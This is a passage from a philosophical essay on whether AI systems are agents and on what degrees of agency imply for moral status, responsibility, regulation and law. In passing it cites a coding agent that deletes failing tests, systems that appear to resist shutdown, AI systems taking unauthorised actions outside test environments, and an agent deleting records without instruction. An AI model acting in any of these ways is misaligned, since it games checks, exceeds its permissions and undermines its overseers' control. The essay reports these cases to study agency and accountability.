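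Chalmers offers a way to postpone this dispute. A system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, and "quasi-desires" are defined the same way. Interpretivists think that this is all there is to believing and desiring, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. He calls language models "quasi-agents". An engineer can then say that the coding agent quasi-believes the fault is in the payment module, and predict which file it will open, without settling whether it really believes this.

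Chalmers admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robotic vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover it. Congdon objects that the 1960s chatbot ELIZA would also have quasi-desires, although talking to it was nothing like talking to a modern model. Congdon suggests saying instead that models "predict" and "steer".

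It is not a serious fault that these terms apply so easily, since they are only meant to describe behaviour, but it limits what follows from them. All quasi-agents have quasi-beliefs, so having them doesn't distinguish a coding agent from a vacuum cleaner. To compare the two, we still have to ask how many quasi-beliefs each has, how stable they are and how well the system combines them, which requires something like Dung's dimensions.

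### Acting for reasons

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that some AI systems act for reasons, which on the standard conception is closely connected with agency. His argument, as Dung reports it, concerns "model-based" reinforcement learning systems, which choose actions by predicting their results. In a maze, such a system might turn left because it represents that the left-hand path leads to the exit. Butlin concludes that the system acts on facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals.

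Dung replies that this shows only goal-directed control, which is already part of his first dimension. When a person reaches for a cup, her brain calculates how to move her arm, but she usually cannot reflect on these calculations, and they are not *her* reasons for reaching. Dung therefore thinks the relevant states must belong to the system as a whole, which may require the system to represent its reasons as reasons and to approve or reject them. Butlin grants that philosophers often mean something more demanding than his version.

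Dung's requirement may be too strong for animals. A dog that goes to the door because it has heard the car seems to have a reason for going, although it probably never asks whether the reason is good. Dung allows for such cases.

It is also unclear how far Butlin's argument covers coding agents. Companies train many language models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding good chains of reasoning. But a system can learn from rewards without representing outcomes, like the rat that presses a lever merely out of habit, so the answer depends on what the training produced. The test involving the feature the company is about to delete would be relevant here too.

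### Goals that come from other people

Even if a coding agent has something like a goal, an engineer gave it that goal. At the May 2026 symposium, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that agency in the philosophical sense involves pursuing one's own ends, whereas AI systems, though they adapt to their surroundings, pursue ends that people assign to them.

Popa develops this objection in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. She imagines software that monitors people's mental health and overestimates their risk of self-harm when the signs are ambiguous. This policy makes sense because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, not because of anything in how the software works. The software may set sub-goals, such as finding out how someone slept, but Popa thinks these only serve the goals of the people who designed and approved it.

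She contrasts this with evolution, where natural selection explains why a bird's wing looks designed for flying even though no one designed it. AI systems did have a designer with a purpose, so an explanation that leaves out that purpose is incomplete.

Popa grants AI systems minimal agency, because they do something by themselves according to a goal or norm. In her view, only more advanced agents, such as adult humans, pursue their own goals. Her conclusion is therefore compatible with a graded view and close to Dung's account of high autonomy.

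The stronger claim, that a goal someone else supplied can never be an agent's own, is hard to defend. Farmers bred sheepdogs to round up sheep because the farmers wanted it done, but a sheepdog now wants to do it too, and will try it with ducks or children if there are no sheep. So a desire can be an agent's own even if it came from what someone else wanted. Chai and Railton likewise say that the general idea of agency neither requires goals to come from outside nor rules it out.

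Popa could answer that the dog has a real desire, whereas the software only behaves as if it had one. But that is Hattiangadi's objection, and it would also apply to software that chose its goals without help.

Sometimes a system also pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Suppose an engineer tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the failing tests. Neither the engineer nor the company that trained the model wanted that. Popa can call this a design failure, as she does with a toy robot that knocks over a child it is trying to entertain. That may be the right way to decide who should have prevented the failure, but it is odd to attribute the system's goal to people who never had it.

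### The enactivist verdict

Barandiaran and Almendros accept that theories on which minds process representations make it hard to deny that language models are agents. Someone who takes an umbrella because she has read that it will rain draws an inference from information about the world, and a language model can draw the same inference. They reject these theories as too liberal and argue that language models do not meet the enactivist conditions of individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry.

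A language model does not produce or maintain itself. People build it and keep it running, and its activity does not change it, since its parameters are the same after a conversation as before. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say what the individual would be, because the input text is separate from the operations that transform it, and the hardware works the same way whatever it processes.

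A language model also has no norms of its own. Nothing happens to it when it gives a wrong answer, whereas a bacterium that swims the wrong way may die. Engineers chose the formula that defines success in its training. Its output has the structure of purposeful behaviour because it learns from text that people wrote with purposes in mind, and further training keeps that output within limits people find acceptable. Barandiaran and Almendros think this falls short of acting with a purpose.

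They are less definite about interactional asymmetry. They compare a chatbot, which only reacts to prompts, to something rolling downhill along a fixed path. But each word it produces becomes part of its next input, and tools and memory strengthen this effect, so a well-designed agent can partly reshape its own path.

Current coding agents weaken one part of their case. They wrote that a model never "realizes" its mistake unless someone prompts it, but a coding agent that runs its own tests can detect a failed repair without being told. This does not change their main point, because the agent is checking its work against an engineer's standard and does not need the repair to succeed to keep existing.

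The enactivist account might allow for artificial agents, because it holds that a person's habits and commitments can also form a self-maintaining individual, as when someone works hard to write a good paper because he thinks of himself as a philosopher. A defender of artificial agency might say the same of a system that kept rewriting its notes and relied on them to decide what to do. But stored notes, unlike habits, don't fade when they aren't used. To satisfy an enactivist, the system would probably need to work to preserve a pattern of activity that it could lose by acting badly.

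In "Transforming Agency", Barandiaran and Almendros propose that language models are "interlocutor automata", or libraries that can talk. At the 2026 symposium, Barandiaran suggested that current AI may be intelligence without agency, whereas Floridi describes systems like GPT as agency without intelligence. The two may still agree about everything such a system does, because they use different tests for agency. Floridi asks only whether the system can act without outside control, while Barandiaran asks whether anything matters to it.

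### Holding humans to the same standard

Sebo warned at the symposium against applying stricter standards to AI than to humans, whose biology and upbringing shape them too. This suggests a parity argument against some of the denials:

1. If agency requires something that adult humans lack, then adult humans are not agents.
2. Adult humans are agents.
3. Therefore, agency does not require anything that adult humans lack.

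The argument works well against the requirement that an agent choose its own ultimate goals. People do not choose to care about food, company or their children because of earlier goals that they also chose. If having goals that ultimately came from elsewhere disqualifies a coding agent from being an agent, it also disqualifies the engineer who started it.

The argument does not apply to a weaker requirement, that an agent be able to change some of its deepest aims. Many people do this, for example by losing their faith or giving up a career to look after a parent. A coding agent that only ever adds steps towards its assigned task would not meet this requirement. The requirement is not unfair to machines, although it may exclude many animals.

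Parity also does not refute Hattiangadi's conclusion, since humans do have beliefs and desires. It counts only against some reasons for it. If a complete description of a system in terms of calculations ruled out beliefs, a complete description of a person in terms of neurons might rule them out too. And if occasional absurd mistakes showed that a system had no beliefs, almost no humans would have beliefs either.

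The enactivist denial that language models are agents still stands. Human bodies constantly replace their own cells and would soon die if they stopped, so humans pass the test of self-maintenance that language models fail. Newborn babies and patients on dialysis also pass, even though they depend on others to stay alive, because their bodies still produce their own tissues. Other people only supply the conditions in which this can continue. To answer the enactivists, one has to argue that agency does not require self-maintenance.

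Even where the parity argument succeeds, it shows only that agents need not choose their ultimate goals, which leaves open whether a coding agent has any goals at all.

### If nothing is an agent

An eliminativist can reject premise 2 of the parity argument. If agency requires an endless series of choices that nobody has made, she will say that humans are not agents, and so no AI system is an agent either.

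The conclusion that nothing is an agent applies equally to the engineer, her dog and the chair she sits on, so it gives no reason to treat the coding agent differently from any of them. It also gives no reassurance about what the system will do. A manager who worries that a coding agent may delete the company's records overnight has just as much reason to worry if nothing is an agent, because the system has the same permissions and will run the same commands.

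Hattiangadi's denial is different because it implies that humans have something language models lack. It could also support predictions. A model that only reproduced patterns in its training data would probably do badly at tasks that required it to find out something new and change its plans accordingly. Coding agents that finish long, unfamiliar tasks are evidence against that prediction. If the denial is instead compatible with any behaviour, the manager can take no more comfort from it than from eliminativism.

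The same is true of the enactivist verdict. A system to which nothing matters has no survival of its own to protect, but it might still keep itself running because it cannot finish its task if it is shut down. At the symposium, audience members asked about AI systems that appear to resist shutdown. Some participants thought this might be a sign of emerging agency, and others replied that behaviour alone does not show that a system has desires. An operator who has to switch such a system off needs to know whether it will resist, and can test for this without first settling that disagreement.

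## What do degrees of agency mean for responsibility, moral status and law?

An operator who knows how a system will react to shutdown may still wonder whether switching it off would wrong it, and who should pay for any damage it has done. If agency comes in degrees, the answers may seem to come in degrees too. A system with half as much agency as a person would then deserve half as much blame for the damage, or half as much protection from being switched off.

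Even if agency comes in degrees, blame and protection can depend on it without coming in degrees themselves. The right to vote depends on age, but a voter of fifty has no more votes than a voter of twenty. Anyone who thinks that blame or protection should vary with the degree of agency needs a reason specific to blame or protection.

### Rawls's circle

In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls used a comparison with geometry to explain how people can be equals although their abilities differ. Imagine a circle of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). A point (*x*, *y*) is inside it if

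*x*² + *y*² < 1.

Rawls called being inside a circle a "range property". Floris (2023), in *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality*, defines a range property as the yes-or-no property of having some graded properties within a specific range. For example, in a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), the point (0.9, 0.3) is near the edge, because its squared distance from the centre is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, but it is inside the circle just as much as the centre is. The point (0.9, 0.5) is outside, because its squared distance is 1.06.

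Rawls used the term "moral personality" for the capacity to have a conception of one's own good and a sense of justice. He thought that everyone who has this capacity to at least a minimum degree has an equal claim to justice, even if some people have much more of it.

Range properties also work when agency has several dimensions. The points (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) are both inside the circle, although each has the higher value on one coordinate. Likewise, two beings could have equal status even if there were no answer to which had more agency.

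The comparison shows only that equal status is possible. Being over 1.8 metres tall is also a range property, but it doesn't give people rights. Rawls's critics object that he did not explain why moral personality is the right property, or why differences above the minimum don't matter. According to Christiano (2014), anyone who bases equality on rational capacities must choose how to treat those differences.

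In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) defends Rawls by appealing to respect. He argues that respecting people includes not acting on assessments of how far their capacities exceed the minimum. Suppose officials at a polling station tested how well each voter could plan and gave the best planners extra votes. The voters could reasonably feel insulted even if the test was accurate.

This is a good reason for a state not to rank its citizens, but some assessments are still necessary. A hospital has to assess its surgeons, and someone has to look at a being's capacities at least once to find out whether it meets the minimum. Developers inspect the capacities of AI systems all the time, and Carter's argument gives them no reason to stop unless a system might already meet the minimum.

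*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) adds the objection that, wherever the threshold lies, beings just above it differ only slightly from beings just below it, which seems a poor reason to protect some and not others. Someone who thinks the threshold is vague can avoid naming an exact point, but still has to explain why status rises from nothing to its full level over such a small range. The best explanation would be that something new begins there, as bubbles form when water boils. For example, a being that begins to understand fairness can make agreements and keep them because it is fair to do so. But children come to understand fairness gradually, so it may not provide a clear boundary either.

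### The case for proportional treatment

If moral status rose in proportion to agency, there would be no sudden jump to explain. This view also fits the judgement, which many people share, that it is worse to kill a chimpanzee than a bee. A threshold at adult human reasoning gives neither animal any status, whereas a threshold at minimal goal-directedness gives a bacterium the same status as a person.

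The trouble comes at the top of the scale. If status keeps rising with agency, a gifted planner has a stronger right to life than her neighbour, and an AI system that surpassed everyone on every dimension would matter more than any human being. One way to avoid this is to let status rise with agency only up to a certain level, *t*:

status = *a*/*t* if *a* is less than *t*, and 1 otherwise,

where *a* is the amount of agency. If *t* is 10, a being with 5 units has a status of 0.5, while beings with 10 and 20 units both have a status of 1.

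This formula protects equality among most adults, but not for babies or people with severe cognitive disabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes the highest degree of moral status as including a very strong presumption against destroying a being or experimenting on it. Few people would accept that a baby's inability to plan weakens this presumption. Those who reject that idea must base a baby's status at least partly on something other than planning, such as its capacity to feel.

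Differences in agency could still affect how people should treat a being without affecting its moral status. Someone with plans for the next twenty years arguably loses more by dying than an animal that lives from day to day, and a dog loses nothing if it cannot vote. People who give equal weight to equal interests can therefore treat a person and a dog very differently. They disagree with supporters of proportional status when the interests are the same. Proportional status implies that a dog's pain matters less than a person's equally severe pain, which is hard to justify by pointing out that the person is better at planning.

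### Which dimensions matter?

Someone with locked-in syndrome may score 0 on efficacy, but nobody thinks this weakens her right to life. A factory inspector, however, has good reason to care about a robot's efficacy. The table suggests which of Dung's five dimensions bear on four practical questions.

| Question | Most relevant dimensions | Other relevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Does it matter morally for its own sake? | Goal-directedness, planning, intentionality | Whether it can feel |
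| Can it deserve blame? | Intentionality | Whether it understands right and wrong |
| How closely should people supervise it? | Autonomy, efficacy, planning | How reliable it is |
| Who should pay for damage it causes? | Autonomy, efficacy | Who could have prevented the damage |

On the most common view, moral status depends on the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Dung notes that some philosophers think a form of agency could be enough for moral status without this capacity. He does not take a side, but argues that a being without minimal goal-directedness could not have moral status based on agency, because it would not seek or avoid anything. Having goals is not enough, since it may not matter to the being whether it reaches them. Intentionality could make them matter, because a being that reflects on its goals and endorses them seems to care about them.

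When people supervise a system with little autonomy or efficacy, they can stop it by no longer helping it, provided that they notice something is wrong and the system does not deceive them. Whether it has anything like feelings makes little difference to their ability to stop it.

The answers to the first two questions in the table can also differ for the same being. A newborn has moral status but deserves no blame. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, suggest that the reverse might be true of a future machine, which could guide its behaviour by moral requirements without being conscious. They think only conscious beings matter morally for their own sake, so such a machine would have duties to people, who would owe it nothing in return.

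### Why moral agency takes more than agency

A bear that takes food from a campsite is an agent, but Formosa and colleagues point out that it does not deserve blame for stealing. A bear that planned this weeks in advance would have more agency, but it still would not deserve blame, because it would have no idea that the food belonged to anyone.

Kenneth Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* names two capacities that a moral agent needs. One is free choice, which is missing when someone has been given a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which requires at least a basic grasp of concepts such as "good" and "obligatory". According to Formosa and colleagues, the standard view is that both capacities require consciousness.

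In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) rejects the requirement that moral agents be conscious and distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. One kind can act wrongly without being responsible for it, while the other can also be responsible. By contrast, a gust of wind or a giraffe that destroys someone's house has done nothing wrong. Semler thinks current AI systems are neither kind of moral agent, because they do not act intentionally, respond to moral reasons or understand morality well enough.

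A person must understand right and wrong well enough to deserve any blame, but above that threshold responsibility comes in degrees. A driver who runs a red light while reading a message deserves more blame than one who does so because a pharmacist gave him the wrong pills. Both are equally capable of being responsible, but the first had more control at the time. Greater skill does not automatically bring more blame, though it can remove an excuse. For example, an experienced pilot can't claim that she didn't know what a warning light meant.

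A threshold can be hard to locate even when someone has described what it depends on. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) proposes that an AI system must have agency, an understanding of other minds and self-awareness to be a person. Ward defines agency as something a system has "to the extent that" it adapts robustly in pursuit of coherent goals, but does not say how much of it a person needs. The threshold matters because Ward thinks that controlling AI systems may be ethically untenable if they are persons.

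### Profiles for governance

Regulators can use degrees of agency without settling any question about moral status. In *Nature* in August 2026, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed rating AI agents' autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each from 0 to 5. Goal complexity is how well a system can divide a goal into smaller ones and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can perform. A system can rate higher on one than on the other. *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the example of a system that manages the world's air traffic, which has very complex goals in a single field. A simple household assistant may do easy tasks in many fields.

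The 2025 version of the paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, includes profiles of a Waymo driverless car and of the 2024 language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools.

| Dimension | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo car | What it helps regulators decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 4 | How closely people should monitor it |
| Efficacy | 3 | 4 | How strict the safety requirements should be |
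| Goal complexity | 4 | 4 | How to check that it pursues the right goals |
| Generality | 3 | 2 | Whether rules for one sector are enough |

Neither system is more agentic in every respect. The car needs closer monitoring because it makes decisions in traffic that nobody can reverse, but traffic law can cover most of what it does. The language model could give medical advice and also handle someone's money, so no single sector's regulator could cover all its uses. Asking which system is "more agentic" would not help a regulator choose between these kinds of rules.

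The efficacy scale is the least convincing part. It combines how much control a system has with the kind of environment it acts in. If one numbers the levels of control from 1 (constrained) to 3 (comprehensive), and the environments from 1 (simulated) through 2 (mediated) to 3 (physical), the scores follow the formula

efficacy = control + environment − 1,

except that a system that only observes always gets 0. A system with comprehensive control of a video game therefore has the same score, 3, as one with constrained control of physical objects. This raises the same problem about weights as any other total. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scores as initial guidance and say that the weights may need to change.

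The three environments also leave out an important case. Software that pays salaries without anyone's approval is not in a simulation and does not handle physical objects. Its environment is not "mediated" either, because a system in a mediated environment affects the world only through people. Current coding agents often work in the same kind of environment as this payroll software.

A system's profile depends on its tools and permissions and can quickly become out of date, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing agents for each use. Licensing a model regardless of what it is connected to would ignore much of what determines the risk.

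### A cap on agency

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to measure agency and limit it directly. They use three dimensions, which they think are distinct from intelligence:

- preference rigidity, or how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks;
- independent operation, or how far it proceeds without asking people for guidance;
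- goal persistence, or how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail.

Their method relies on probes, like the one Arghal and colleagues used to reconstruct a map from a language model's internal activity. One probe would measure each dimension, and another would supply a direction in which to push the activity. If *h* is the activity in one layer of the network and *v* is that direction, the system would replace *h* with

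*h* + *αv*,

where *α* determines how hard it pushes. An operator could use this as a slider to turn the system's persistence up or down. Regulators could then require tests before release, set different limits for different industries and ban systems above a fixed ceiling. Insurers could charge more for systems with higher scores.

Boddy and Joseph say that their approach still needs empirical testing. This may be difficult, since Arghal and colleagues' preliminary attempts to change a language model's choices worked only when they altered every layer at once. A developer who had to keep a score below a limit might also train the model until the probe gave a low reading, whether or not the model's behaviour had changed.

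A low score would not guarantee safety. None of the three dimensions includes efficacy, so an easily redirected system with access to a bank's accounts could score lower than a persistent one that only plays chess. High scores are also sometimes desirable. Boddy and Joseph suggest that a system in critical infrastructure should have high persistence, for reliability, but low rigidity and independence. This suggests that regulators should limit particular dimensions in particular settings. A single ceiling on agency would be simpler, but it might also rule out systems that need high persistence to be reliable.

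### Cut-off points in law

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one that can operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Autonomy can therefore come in degrees, and a system needs only some independence from human involvement to meet this part of the definition. The Act bases most of its requirements on what people use a system for. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, faces stricter rules than a spam filter, even if the two are equally autonomous.

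Laws can make some consequences gradual, such as a fine that rises with a driver's speed or an insurance premium that rises with risk. But a court must either enforce a contract or not, and an official must either allow a company to sell a product or forbid it. People also need to know in advance which rules apply to them. Lawmakers therefore have to divide a continuum into a small number of categories at some point.

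Drawing a line has several drawbacks. Nearly identical systems just above and just below it face very different rules. Developers have a reason to stop just short of the line, or to split one system into two that each fall below it. Measurements are also imperfect. Suppose a regulator requires a licence for systems that score 50 or more out of 100, and the test has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. A system with a true level of 45 would then wrongly need a licence about 16% of the time, and one with a true level of 55 would wrongly be exempt equally often.

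More lines make each step smaller but leave more results open to dispute. If companies contest any result within 2 points of a line, one line leaves 4 points of a 100-point scale open to dispute, while five well-spaced lines leave 20. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong classification does.

Lawmakers can make a cut-off less rigid by allowing exceptions. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Companies can argue that a model above the cut-off is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below it. The number of calculations is an imperfect sign of danger, but it is easier to measure than agency. A somewhat arbitrary cut-off can still be justified if there is good reason to have one and its position is reasonable. That defence works for a licence, because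 lawmakers can change the rules later. It is much less reassuring for moral status, because people who misplace that cut-off may be mistreating everything they wrongly exclude.

### Legal agency without moral agency

The law also has to decide who can make contracts, own property and pay damages. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, argues that researchers mostly equate agency with moral agency. Separating the two lets us consider legal agency for an AI system without assuming that it is a moral agent. Fourie classifies agency by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations.

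| Who or what acts | Moral agency | Legal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Individual human, such as a competent adult | Conventional | Conventional |
| Group of humans, such as a nation | Contested | Contested |
| Non-human individual, such as an animal or AI system | Controversial | Controversial |
| Non-human collective, such as a corporation | Contested | Conventional |

A corporation can be a legal agent whether or not it is a moral agent. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can be morally at fault, but courts can enforce its contracts without settling that question. Fourie also distinguishes legal agency from legal personhood. A baby is a legal person because it has rights, such as the right to inherit a house, but it is not a legal agent because it cannot create rights and duties by its own actions, for example by selling the house.

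In 2026 AI developers disclosed that some systems under test had taken unauthorised actions outside their test environments, and Fourie points out that the actions were not ascribed to any particular agent. Developers and companies can answer for many such cases. But Fourie thinks it may be worth giving a system some legal agency when it acts persistently, in ways that are hard to detect and that nobody can trace to a human decision. This would add accountability without replacing the responsibility of developers, owners or users.

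The legal question remains open even when it is separated from the moral one. Fourie expects that working out how to hold such systems accountable would be even more complex than giving them legal agency. To make a system pay damages, the law would have to give it money or insurance, and a company would have to provide the money. Fourie replies that employees remain legal agents while they work for a company, so a penalty for the system need not simply become a penalty for its owner. But an employee, unlike such a system, has savings and a career to lose. It is unclear what penalizing the system would achieve that penalizing the company would not, unless the penalty changes what the system does or compensates the victim.

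### What elimination would do to responsibility

Suppose lawyers and engineers stop calling AI systems agents but still use the word for people. If a system then causes harm, responsibility falls on those who built, sold or used it, as it does when a lift's brakes fail. This works well if one of them could have foreseen and prevented the harm.

A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses only the destination. Chai and Railton note that such taxis would be useless if riders had to specify every action, and that the car has no time to consult anyone before avoiding an accident. If the car makes a reasonable-looking but fatal choice that its developers could not have predicted, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Calling the car an agent does not close the gap, because a car that doesn't understand right and wrong does not deserve blame either. The law can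 still compensate victims by making someone pay without proof of fault, as many legal systems do with the keepers of dangerous animals.

Semler thinks people who delegate moral decisions to AI systems do something wrong, even if the results are accurate, because they replace what should be moral actions with mere behaviour. If so, they can be held responsible for delegating, whether or not they could have foreseen any harm. This seems too strict to apply to every case. For example, a hospital that uses software to apply its own published waiting-list rules is arguably still making the decisions itself.

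Eliminating agency everywhere would have much wider effects:

1. Only agents can be responsible for what happens.
2. Nothing is an agent.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for what happens, including the developers of AI systems.

A company could not use this argument to blame its software, and critics who use premise 2 could not blame the company either. An eliminativist could still support rules that make companies pay for damage, because such rules lead to safer products, but she could not say that a company deserves to pay. If punishing an innocent engineer would deter others just as well, she could not object that he had done nothing wrong, because she thinks nobody ever does anything. She would need another reason to object, such as the fear people would feel if anyone could be punished.

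Moral status would be less affected. A dog that feels pain has an interest in avoiding it even if nothing is an agent. Only the kinds of status that rest on agency would lose their basis. Responsibility could also survive if "agent" is an absolute term like "flat", because engineers come much closer than infants to complete control over what they do. The law could then hold people responsible when they come close enough, and being close enough would be another range property.

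### Does talk of agents shift blame?

Timaite and Castelle warn that calling AI systems agents may help companies avoid blame. "The agent deleted the records", for example, leaves out the people who gave it access. But the word need not have this effect. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) criticises companies that "let their AI agents slip out of control". He calls the systems agents and still blames the companies. People do the same when they call a dog vicious and blame its owner for leaving the gate open.

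Two people can each be fully to blame for the same harm, as when they push a car off a cliff together. Saying that a system did something therefore need not reduce the blame its developer deserves. Damages are different because they have a fixed total. If a court assigned 30% of a £1 million loss to a system with no money, and nobody else had to cover its share, the victim would receive only £700,000. Anyone who proposes legal agency for AI systems has to prevent this, for example by requiring insurance or making the company liable for the full amount.

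Refusing to describe systems as agents can also hide that a system, rather than a person, chose an action. Suppose an engineer asks a system to speed up a database, and it deletes old records without being told to. "The company deleted the records" correctly identifies who should pay, but suggests that someone at the company chose to delete them. Investigators who believe this will look for the person who gave the order. If they know the system chose to delete the records, they will instead ask why it had permission to do so, whether it had done anything similar in testing, and which other databases it can reach.
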